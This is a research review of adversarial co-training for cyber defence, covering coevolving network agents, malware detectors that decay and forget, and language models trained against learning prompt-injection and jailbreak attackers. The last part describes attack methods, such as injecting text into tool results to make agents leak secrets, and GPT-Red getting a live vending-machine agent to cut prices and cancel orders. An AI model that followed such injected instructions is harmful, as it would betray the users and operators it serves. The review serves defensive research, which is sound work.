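CAGE Challenge 4 pits a team of five defenders against up to six attackers. The defenders' best possible score is zero, and they lose points when ordinary users cannot do their work, even if a defender's own action caused the problem. The organisers supplied attackers that do not learn. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulator so that both teams could evolve.

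Each evolving side had a population of ten controllers, in which the better ones reproduced and their offspring were varied at random. Some controllers were tables that gave the probability of each action in each state. Others were short Python programs of if-then rules that chose an action based on what the agent could see, such as the number of connections to a machine. In one variant, a language model varied the programs by rewriting them. Attackers could scan, break in, gain higher privileges and degrade services, and defenders could monitor, set up decoys, restore machines and block traffic.

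As a baseline, Hemberg and colleagues evolved one side against a fixed opponent. The best defenders always reached the perfect score of zero, and the attackers kept improving throughout. When both sides evolved, each controller played every opposing controller and received its average score. Both sides' performance then peaked lower and stayed at its peak for less time. In runs with tables whose probabilities could take any value, the defenders rarely reached zero. When the probabilities could take only four values, scores stayed level for several generations. Runs with programs showed signs of oscillation.

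Lower peaks don't show that coevolution produced worse agents, since an opponent that adapts is harder to beat than a fixed one. Hemberg and colleagues note that the best score could fall from one generation to the next, even though they always kept the best controller, because its opponents had changed. Comparing the two ways of training would require testing both sets of defenders against the same unfamiliar attackers, and they list the lack of such a test as a limitation. They also did not test the defenders against earlier attackers, so it is unclear whether the defenders improved over the whole run or only kept up with their latest opponents.

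The signs of cycling are also tentative. Each setting had six trials, some as short as 20 generations, and the charts don't show how much the trials differed. The level scores could mean that both sides had settled, or that neither could find an improvement.

### One round of attack and retraining

Potteiger and colleagues trained the two sides in turn, each against a frozen opponent, as in PSRO. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues argue that defenders must devise the best attacks before they can find the best defence this way.

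The main defender was KEEP, one of King and colleagues' graph-based agents, which had trained against B-line and Meander on the CAGE Challenge 2 network. The attacker had two new moves, flooding and the stealthier break-in. Flooding a machine also stops the attacker from advancing on it, so flooding is mainly useful for distracting the defender. The attacker therefore has to make several moves with no immediate benefit, and the simulator's standard reward gives it little guidance during them.

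Potteiger and colleagues replaced that reward with one based on progress through a sequence of stages. The attacker earns points for flooding at least three machines, then for breaking into the enterprise servers, then for reaching the operational server, and finally for disrupting it repeatedly. In the full version, the attacker's policy also receives the stage it has reached as an input.

Attacker success was the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server. With both new moves available, an attacker trained on the standard reward succeeded 15% of the time against KEEP, compared with 63% for one trained on the staged reward. Testing with only the standard reward would have made KEEP look much safer than it was. A trained attacker may fail because of how it was trained rather than because the defence is strong.

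Cardiff's switching defender had held both scripted attackers to a 0% success rate, but an attacker trained with the staged reward succeeded 66% of the time using only the original moves. The defender had overfitted to the scripts. KEEP still held such an attacker to 0% and broke down only when the attacker gained new abilities.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They couldn't easily retrain Cardiff's defender because of its hand-written switching rule. The table gives KEEP's average reward against the learned attacker, with attacker success in brackets.

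| New moves available to the attacker | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

Retraining almost eliminated the learned attacker's success. Against the original attackers, KEEP's reward fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 for B-line, and from −16.8 to between −18.8 and −21.7 for Meander. Neither attacker ever disrupted the server. Potteiger and colleagues call the decline marginal, although the penalties grew by 12% to 67%.

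KEEP retained its earlier competence while continuing to train against the original attackers. The experiment therefore supports mixing old opponents into retraining, but it doesn't show how much KEEP would have forgotten without them.

All three attackers in the final test were also in the retraining mixture, so the retrained defender was never tested against an unfamiliar one. The most informative next step would have been to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it with the same staged reward. If the new attacker still failed after 12,500 games, the number the first attacker needed, that would suggest that retraining had removed the weakness. Success would suggest that the defender now had a different weakness.

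### When the repair becomes the target

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model coding agents write attack and defence programs for a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations. After each generation, each side saw the opposing programs and the results, then revised its own programs. The language models' weights stayed the same.

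The car had to drive 60 metres along a clear road. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped it from arriving. The defender responded with a recovery program that sent commands directly to the car's controls, and in the third generation the car arrived every time. But the program switched off part of itself whenever it detected another program sending commands on the same channel. In the fourth generation, an attacker exploited this new weakness by sending commands on that channel, and the car crashed.

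For the robot, Benaharon and colleagues ran each attack without a defence and each defence without an attack. They then calculated

recovery = (J − A) / (C − A),

where J is the quality of the walk with both programs running, A is its quality under attack with no defence, and C is its quality with neither. A recovery of 1 means that the defence restored normal walking. This prevents a harmless attack from making a defence look good, which is the mistake that CyberBattleSim's first scores invited. The robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 contests, but 14 of those successes came against attacks that had failed even with no defence. Against attacks that worked, it succeeded in 11 of 90.

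Some attackers learned to stay just inside the defender's limits. After the defender tightened its filter for false tilt readings, the robot completed two of its next three walks under that attack. Later attackers introduced other false readings gradually enough to pass the filter. Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the defences recovered from particular attacks but did not become robust in a lasting way. They did one run for each machine, used no outside attackers, and left tests against earlier attacks to future work.

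*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) includes earlier attacks in the defender's training. The attacker learns to disrupt a digital twin, a detailed simulation of an industrial plant, without setting off the defender's detectors. In each round, the defender's training data is 50% normal operation, 20% new attacks, 10% altered copies of those new attacks, and 20% attacks from earlier rounds. The paper doesn't report how detection of earlier attacks changed from round to round, so its results can't show whether this mixture kept the defender from forgetting them.

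In a simulated chemical plant, the defender's F1 score, which penalises missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a stealthy attack found by the simulated attacker. The defender had trained on that attack, so the score is little evidence that it would recognise a different one. Malikussaid and Sutiyo accept that such improvement is expected, but say their aim was a process for finding and fixing unknown weaknesses. The attack suggests that the process can find them, because the original detectors mistook its first stage, a slow increase in coolant flow over 90 minutes, for normal drift. The attacker then moved two valves at once to cause a failure.

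### Opponents from outside the training run

Two recent tests suggest that defenders' results would change against attackers from outside their training. *Trident* (2026) uses language models to write attack programs against trained defenders in two simulators, CAGE Challenge 4 and CyberWheel, and these programs found weaknesses that the usual scripted attackers had missed. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), every defender's score dropped significantly against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that this attacker preferred a route with fewer steps visible to the defender. Both tests show that scripted attackers can make a defender look too strong, but neither compares joint training of attackers and defenders with training defenders alone.

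*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that comparison in a two-player game. It estimates how exploitable a policy is by training a new opponent against it and measuring how often that opponent succeeds. Policies that had trained alone were easier to exploit than almost all of those from two-player training, but new opponents still succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time against policies from three two-player methods. Joint training may work better in other settings, since *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that self-play made language models more robust in held-out tests. Whether it makes network defenders harder to exploit remains an open question, because Kunz, Hemberg, Potteiger and their colleagues did not train new attackers against their finished defenders.

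## Malware and intrusion detectors updated over time

Timestamped archives contain real malware and network traffic, so researchers don't have to rely on invented attackers as they do with simulators. They can train a detector on data from one period and test it on data from the next.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Researchers usually test a machine learning model by shuffling the samples, training on one part and testing on the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation repeats this ten times, so that each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Shuffling malware samples lets a detector train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware also comes in families, groups of programs that share much of their code. A random split usually puts some members of every family into the training set, so the detector only has to recognise other members of families it has already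 seen. In real use, it also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. In cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

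The mix of samples can also make test results misleading. If the harmless apps are newer than the malware, a detector can separate the two by age, for instance by checking for Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. An unrealistic share of malware can hide the decay altogether. MaMaDroid, trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, scored 0.96 when 90% of the apps in both sets were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates that put the real share between 6% and 19%.

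### The label-and-retrain loop

Detectors decay because malware and harmless software both keep changing. Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025), in *MADAR*, counted the families in a large collection of Windows malware from 2018. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared again in February, alongside 425 others. To keep up, an operator can run a loop like this every month or quarter:

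1. The detector gives each new sample a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious).
2. A selection rule picks a few samples for inspection. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, takes the scores closest to the cutoff between harmless and malicious.
3. An analyst examines these samples and labels them.
4. The system retrains the detector on the new labels together with old samples. Reusing old samples in this way is called replay.
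5. The new version takes over until the next update.

Labelling (step 3) is the bottleneck. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, labelling all of the roughly 3,000 apps in each month of their test data would take 37 days of work, while labelling 10% would take less than four. Labelling 10% raised Drebin's average score over the two years from 0.58 to 0.80, close to the 0.82 it reached when every app was labelled.

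Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, ran the loop on newer data, updating monthly for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 and quarterly for Android apps up to mid-2022. The table shows the average share of malware that one type of detector, a random forest, caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs. The analyst's samples came from BADGE, a rule that selects uncertain samples that differ from each other.

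| How the detector was updated | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Analyst labels 1% of new samples | 69.0% | 74.4% |
| Analyst labels 10% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Analyst labels everything | 86.7% | 83.1% |
| Detector labels 10% itself | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Detector labels 80% itself | 48.1% | 67.9% |

The Windows figures somewhat exaggerate natural decay because they combine two releases of a data set, and each release sampled programs differently. Even so, updating with a tenth of the labels recovered more than 90% of the loss on Windows and about three quarters on Android.

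The selection rule matters most when labels are scarce. With 1% of the Windows samples labelled, the detector caught 59.4% of malware using one form of uncertainty sampling and 67.0% using random selection. With 10% labelled, uncertainty sampling did better, by 85.5% to 79.0%. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a very small batch can be unrepresentative, often because the more common class, harmless or malicious, dominates it or because it contains outliers. Uncertainty sampling also never selects for labelling new malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

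Some detectors can refer cases to an analyst during use. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent that decides whether to classify an Android app itself or pass it to an analyst. Its performance held up better over several years than that of standard classifiers.

### Late labels and home-made labels

In these tests, the analyst's labels are correct and arrive in time for the next update. Real malware labels can take much longer, and *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites delays of between ten days and more than two years. It also simulated a delay on Android apps. With immediate labels, adding a drift detector, which watches for changes in the data and triggers an adjustment, improved detection considerably. When labels came one day late, the version with the drift detector did worse than the one without it, and its precision, the share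 of its alarms that were correct, fell by half.

*ActDroid* (2024) found that realistic labeling delays reduced the best accuracy on Android apps to about 91%. Training on selected samples and rebuilding the model when drift appeared brought it back to 96%. The best model without a delay was not always the best with one, so comparing detectors as if labels arrived instantly can lead to choosing the wrong one.

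Early labels can also be wrong. Researchers often label an app by counting how many antivirus products flag it, and the products' verdicts can take about a year to settle. Once a wrong label enters the store of old samples, it is reused at every retraining. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds new samples back from the store for a fixed period so that their labels can settle.

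When analysts are slow to label new samples, a detector can train on its own high-confidence labels, which researchers call pseudo-labelling. The last two rows of the table show that, on Windows, a detector trained this way did worse than one that never retrained, and using more of its own labels made it worse still. If the detector confidently mistakes a new kind of malware for harmless software, that mistake becomes a training example and makes the next version more confident in the same error. An attacker who can plant samples could encourage such mistakes on purpose.

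More careful pseudo-labelling can do better. *ADAPT* (2025) reports significant gains from it, but also reports that it only delays decay and that a detector may eventually need real labels. Minnei and colleagues found that a few pseudo-labels helped when the system retrained on an analyst's labels first, mainly when the analyst had labelled less than 2% of the samples. Once the analyst had labelled 10%, pseudo-labels added little.

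### When an old family returns

Retraining only on recent samples takes little compute, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting. An attacker can exploit this by reusing old malware instead of writing new malware, which Rahman and colleagues call a retrograde malware attack.

*On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022), an earlier study by Rahman, Wright and Coull, part of the same group, shows how severe the forgetting can be. They trained a neural network to name the family of an Android malware sample. It first learned ten families, then two more at a time until it had seen 18, training only on the latest families at each stage. After each stage, they tested it on every family so far, as if the old ones had returned. Its accuracy averaged 45.3% over the five stages and fell to 19.7% at the worst one. A network that also retrained on all the old samples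 at each stage averaged 99.0%.

An intrusion detector in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) showed the same weakness. A version that never updated recognised the first attack when it returned but missed every new kind. The version that kept learning handled new attacks, but its accuracy dropped whenever an old one returned, regardless of how long the attack had been absent.

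Forgetting is much milder when the detector only has to separate malware from harmless software. Over the 12 months of Windows data from 2018, a network trained only on the newest month averaged 93.0% accuracy on all the months so far, compared with 96.4% for full retraining. Old families often stay in circulation, so the newest month still contains samples of them. The banking malware Emotet, for example, was among the ten most common families in 11 of the 12 months. The family-naming test removed old families completely from later training, which is harsher than most real streams of malware but similar to an attacker reviving a family that had long since disappeared.

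### Three remedies and their costs

Replay is the most direct remedy, but it takes storage and computing time. In the same Windows test, Rahman and colleagues varied the share of old samples that the network reused each month. Reusing 1% raised average accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%, and reusing 20% raised it to 95.0% with about half the training effort of full retraining. Privacy rules or the volume of data may prevent an operator from keeping the old samples that replay needs.

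The choice of which samples to keep matters more when the operator has room for fewer of them. MADAR, the replay method from 2025, stores both typical and unusual members of each family. On Android apps, it reached 96.9% accuracy with 50,000 training samples, close to the 97.3% from retraining on 680,000. Keeping 50,000 samples at random also reached 96.9%, so careful selection gained nothing at that size. With room for only 1,000 samples, careful selection improved accuracy by half a percentage point.

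Regularisation towards old weights does not need the old samples. After learning one task, the system estimates how much its performance depends on each weight, then penalises changes to the important ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method, minimises

loss on new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ is the current value of a weight, wᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too low, the network forgets, and if it is too high, the network can't learn new attacks.

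The table compares EWC with iCaRL, a replay method that stores a limited number of typical samples from each family. The figures are average accuracy at classifying samples by family, from the 2022 study.

| Method | 18 Android families | 100 Windows families |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| EWC | 46.3% | 8.4% |
| iCaRL | 96.2% | 62.8% |
| Retraining on all old samples | 99.0% | 87.7% |

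EWC barely helped on the Android data and made results worse on the Windows data. It protects the weights that earlier tasks rely on, which works best if different tasks rely on different weights. Rahman and colleagues found heavy overlap between the Windows families. Two older replay methods also did badly at separating malware from harmless software, reaching only about 76% to 78%, compared with 93.1% with no remedy for forgetting.

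A third approach gives each new task its own part of the model and freezes the older parts, so new training can't overwrite them. The model therefore grows with every task. Rahman and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because their memory use would be hard to sustain at the scale of malware detection. The system must also choose the right part for each sample. Cardiff's switching defender made a similar choice wrongly when it used its B-line specialist against a slower Meander.

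### What recorded attackers cannot do

Malware authors in 2018 were trying to evade that year's security products, not a detector that researchers trained on their malware years later. In the earlier notation, an archive provides a fixed distribution D, while a deployed detector faces D(π), which depends on its policy π.

Time-stamped data are therefore good evidence of drift and forgetting, which can occur even when no attacker is responding to the detector. They provide almost no evidence about overfitting to an opponent who reacts. For example, retraining may make a detector rely heavily on one feature of last month's malware. If the next month's recorded malware still has that feature, the detector scores well, although a live attacker might have noticed and removed it. For the same reason, steady accuracy on an archive does not show that a detector would be performatively stable in use.

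Even where attackers and defenders did react to each other, the records may not show it. Schroeder and colleagues studied traffic from Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which one team attacks networks that others defend. A classifier trained on 2018 traffic scored 0.996 out of 1 at separating malicious from harmless connections in that year's traffic, but 0.971 on traffic from 2017. The researchers could not attribute the difference to the two sides adapting to each other, because the harmless traffic had also changed between the exercises and they did not know how the teams' methods had changed.

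### Recorded traffic with a learning attacker

Schroeder and colleagues also hypothesised in a 2021 paper that automating both attack and defence would speed up the contest between them, with new attacks and defences appearing within hours or even milliseconds instead of months. In a 2022 workshop abstract, they claimed empirical evidence for this, but the experiments in the 2021 paper examined how attack and defence interact and did not compare the speed of automated and human contests.

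In one experiment, a single retraining on altered traffic stopped most further attacks of the same type. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that this protection would last, because an attacker can usually make larger changes with little effort. When both sides trained continuously, the attacker soon learned to fool the defender reliably, then suddenly lost the ability. The defender recovered briefly before its own performance collapsed. They also describe how an attacker could exploit the defender's forgetting by using one type of disguise for a long time and then switching to another that the defender has not seen recently.

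*Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) combined a learning attacker with the label-and-retrain loop. It used two network traffic datasets, each recorded over five days: CIC-IDS2017, from 2017, and ACI-IoT, from a simulated smart home in 2023. It divided the data into 120 batches, which the attacker and the detector used in alternating turns.

The attacker, or red agent, changes header details in malicious packets, such as how long a packet may travel, whether it may be split up, and how much data the sender will accept at once. These changes are meant to leave the attack working. The red agent earns a reward when the classifier labels the malicious packet as harmless.

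The defender, or blue agent, does not classify packets itself. It chooses how to update the classifier, and may choose more than once per batch:

- label a random selection of new packets;
- label the packets that the classifier is least sure about;
- train on a mix of typical and unusual packets, in the style of MADAR;
- let the classifier label packets itself.

The blue agent receives 10 points if the classifier's accuracy passes a set threshold. Otherwise, it receives 50 times the gain in accuracy minus 10 times the share of the training data used. Labelling uncertain packets earned the highest average reward (0.22), just ahead of random labelling (0.15). The MADAR-style update averaged −1.47 and self-labelling −4.66. The blue agent relied less on self-labelling as it learned. The reward has no separate term for remembering old attacks, so the MADAR-style update's low score doesn't mean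 that replay is useless.

Rivas and colleagues report that two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each raised accuracy by up to 30%. In one set of tests, accuracy rose from 62–65% to 92%. The red agent's next turn reduces this gain. The accuracies in the table are averages of the published results for three algorithms used to train the red agent. For ACI-IoT, they are balanced accuracies, which give malicious and harmless traffic equal weight.

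| Stage | CIC-IDS2017 | ACI-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| Under attack | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| After the blue agent's update | 93.9% | 83.9% |
| Under a renewed attack | 77.3% | 67.5% |

On CIC-IDS2017, updating made the classifier about 11 percentage points better under attack. On ACI-IoT, updating did not improve performance under attack, and it lowered accuracy by 11 points before the attack resumed. The benefit of updating depended on the data, and the headline figure describes the classifier before the attacker responded. Rivas and colleagues did not report how the updated classifier performed against red agents from earlier rounds, so readers can't tell from the results whether it forgot them.

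A small study supports replaying old attacks when updating a detector. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) trained a detector of falsified measurements against one learned attacker after another, and the detector forgot earlier attacks. A detector trained on all the attackers together did better than every other version, including the specialist for the original attack. However, the learned attackers varied little, so much of the test data had already appeared in training.

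### Several attackers in a row

In a follow-up, *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) rewarded each of several red agents for fooling the classifier differently from the others. Four agents attacked in turn, and the blue agent retrained the classifier after each attack. In the setting that allowed the largest changes to packets, accuracy was 89% under the first agent's attack, then 35%, 7% and 4% under the next three. Retraining brought accuracy back to between 88% and 98% each time, but it fell again when the next agent attacked.

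Rivas and Piplai then tested for opponent overfitting by letting each of three agents attack for three rounds before the next took over. They suggest that long exposure to one agent made the classifier specialise and left it vulnerable to the next. But the first agent reduced accuracy to 89%, 32% and 5% in its three rounds, almost the same decline as when a new agent attacked every round. If the classifier had specialised in resisting that agent, the agent's later attacks should have become less successful. It seems more likely that each retraining left weaknesses that any attacker, new or not, could find by learning again.

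The attackers in the follow-up could also change packet features more freely than the 2025 study's red agent, which edited only selected header fields. Some of the altered packets might not work on a real network, so the near-total failures probably overstate what a real intruder could achieve.

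## Language models trained against a learning attacker

Unlike recorded malware, a language model that writes attacks can react to its target. Researchers have mostly used such attackers to train models against jailbreaks, but newer projects also cover prompt injection. Injections work because a language-model agent reads its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions an outsider has planted in an email or web page.

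In the largest documented case of an attacker and defenders learning together, OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026. According to *GPT-Red*, the training started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses it to find weaknesses in its other models and to generate attacks for their training.

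### One training round

Most of the tasks are ordinary ones that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing, reading email and writing code, with an opening added for an attacker. A round works as follows:

1. The system samples a task and one defender from a collection of models.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could insert text, typically the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a simulated secret.
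3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the response and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or out of time, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
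7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprotected files. Without the check in step 4, it could learn to win by altering things that no real outsider controls, and the defender would learn little from losing. Even so, the attacker has more information than most outsiders. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in a trial, and it often sees the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text.

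### Why defenders must also finish the task

A defender that refused every task would never fall for an injection, so *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project in which the attacker writes whole tasks, scores the defender separately on safety and on doing the legitimate part of the task. The defender gets +1 if it stays safe and −1 if it doesn't, then +1 if it does the legitimate part and −1 if it doesn't. On a task with a legitimate part, completing it safely scores 2, while refusing scores 0, the same as doing the work but falling for the attack.

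Other scoring schemes treat the two failures differently. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 whenever the attack succeeds. The attacker gets almost no reward when it fails, whether or not the defender finishes the task. The game is therefore not zero-sum, so the cycling theorems for zero-sum games don't apply to it directly.

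Wang and colleagues also address a mild form of disengagement. Their defender attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between its scores. If the attack succeeds every time and the scores are equally low, the defender learns nothing from that task. They therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary, for both the defender and the attacker.

### Frozen attackers and trained attackers

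OpenAI tested whether training a defender against a learning attacker works better than training it against a fixed one. In controlled experiments with a smaller GPT-5-series defender, it compared three attackers: a frozen language model prompted to write attacks, a frozen model that could also query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. It then tested the resulting defenders on held-out direct injections, which are chat messages meant to override higher-priority instructions.

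Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Comparing the second and third attackers suggests that the attacker's training helped beyond its ability to search. *GPT-Red* presents the result as curves and doesn't quantify the gap.

Two other charts serve as evidence that training was stable. One follows the attacker's success rate against a particular defender. The rate drops when the defender learns to resist a strategy and recovers when the attacker finds another. OpenAI's researchers call this pattern healthy, but the chart would look much the same if the two sides were cycling through the same strategies, as in the two-server game.

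The second chart is better evidence. It shows how saved copies of the attacker from across the run performed against saved copies of the defender, and later attackers are almost always better at breaking every copy of the defender. An attacker that was cycling would have lost its ability to beat some of the earlier defenders. The closest equivalent evidence for the defender is its roughly steady improvement on the held-out injections. These experiments used chat tasks with explicit rules, so they don't establish that the much larger final run was equally stable.

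### One defender or many

*GPT-Red* reports, without figures, that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in preliminary runs with a single defender. Attackers trained against a frozen defender had a similar problem. They overfit to that defender, doing well against it and worse against others.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, including some that were especially robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick then works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its own weakness. To check this, the researchers trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight, and found that the attacks did not always transfer.

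An attacker like this is hard to classify as a specialist or a generalist, because each attack may work against only one defender while the skill of finding attacks carries over to other defenders. The nine-defender test doesn't show whether a varied population also produces better defenders. Finding out would require testing defenders trained with one partner and defenders trained with many against the same unfamiliar attackers.

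Zhang and colleagues come closer with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. Their full method stores past versions of the attacker and defender and mixes them with the current opponents, much as PSRO draws on a pool. Their test attacker has fixed weights but revises its injections in response to the defender's behavior.

| Defender's training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
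| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| With the current attacker only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| With current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then imitation of stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training the defender against a learning attacker lowered the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points compared with training on fixed attacks, and adding past opponents lowered it by about 2 more. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests three times but trained only one defender for each row of results, so part of these small differences could come from luck in training.

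In a separate comparison, also with single runs, training both sides against past opponents worked better than training only one side that way. It also produced a stronger attacker, which succeeded 65.7% of the time against the untrained defender, compared with 58.2% and 63.1% for attackers from the one-sided versions. This supports OpenAI's case for variety, although the gains are modest.

By far the largest improvement came after the joint training. Zhang and colleagues had their stored attackers attack two stronger language models, then trained the defender to imitate the recordings in which those models resisted and finished the task. In matched experiments, starting from the jointly trained defender and using attacks from the stored attackers both helped. Joint training was therefore valuable partly because it supplied attacks for the later imitation training. The 0.2% figure still applies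 to an attacker with fixed weights, and one that trained against the finished defender might do better.

### GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on re-created scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red*, the model found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

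Some of this advantage comes from being able to query the defender. Without special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

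GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, is not yet very good with images, and misses some attacks that people still find. A defender trained mainly on its attacks may therefore have had less practice against those kinds of attack. OpenAI's researchers confirm that GPT-Red has had less training on them, and caution that outscoring people in the contest scenarios doesn't make it better than them in general.

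### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, the production model released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that learned alongside GPT-Red. Its training resembles Potteiger and colleagues' single round of retraining, in which the defender learns from an attacker that no longer changes. Over several model generations, though, training has alternated between attacker and defender. The paper says OpenAI has used attacks from precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, while the company's post says since GPT-5.3.

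OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some data sets and all of agentic coding, in which the model uses many tools to write and run software. The results varied widely between tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the contest scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
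| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | None succeeded |
| Held-out strong attacks, data sets and coding tasks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

Earlier models did much worse. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, compared with fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. The share of one class of direct injections that the models resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that general capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for unnecessary refusals, so it doesn't think the model became safer by doing less.

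Small success rates still matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the stronger injections succeed about 3.8% of the time and that many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate would pass 50% after 18 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. The contest test also leaves out OpenAI's safeguards around the model, so it overstates the risk to users.

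A more serious limitation is that GPT-Red supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then served as the attacker in several of the tests. Most of these scores therefore measure performance on attacks close to the training set T, even when the scenario is new. The human attacks are further from T, but people wrote them in 2025 against other models, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a good score on prewritten attacks can mean little.

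OpenAI built both the attacker and the defender, designed most of the tests and published the results. The comparison between model generations doesn't show how much GPT-Red contributed, since GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. The controlled experiments are better evidence that training against a learning attacker helps, although they used a smaller model.

The most direct test of GPT-5.6 would be to freeze it and train a new attacker against it. OpenAI expects each more robust model to give the next attacker a harder target to learn from, which assumes that weaknesses remain. Its researchers describe robustness as "far from solved".

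### Independent tests with unfamiliar attackers

Self-play on smaller models supports the main points of OpenAI's account, but with less impressive results. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks using a game in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful request to try to get it past the defender, then responds to it as the defender. The attacker also makes some harmless requests look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing those.

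A theorem supports the approach by showing that, at an equilibrium of a zero-sum version of the game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less, so the defender can guarantee at least zero by always refusing. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time and push the defender's score below zero, so the two policies would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and learners in zero-sum games often fail to converge.

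Liu and colleagues tested their defenders against three published attack methods that they had not used in training. PAIR refines a single message over repeated tries, AutoDAN finds messages by optimisation, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table shows attack success rates before and after self-play.

| Defender | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
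| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
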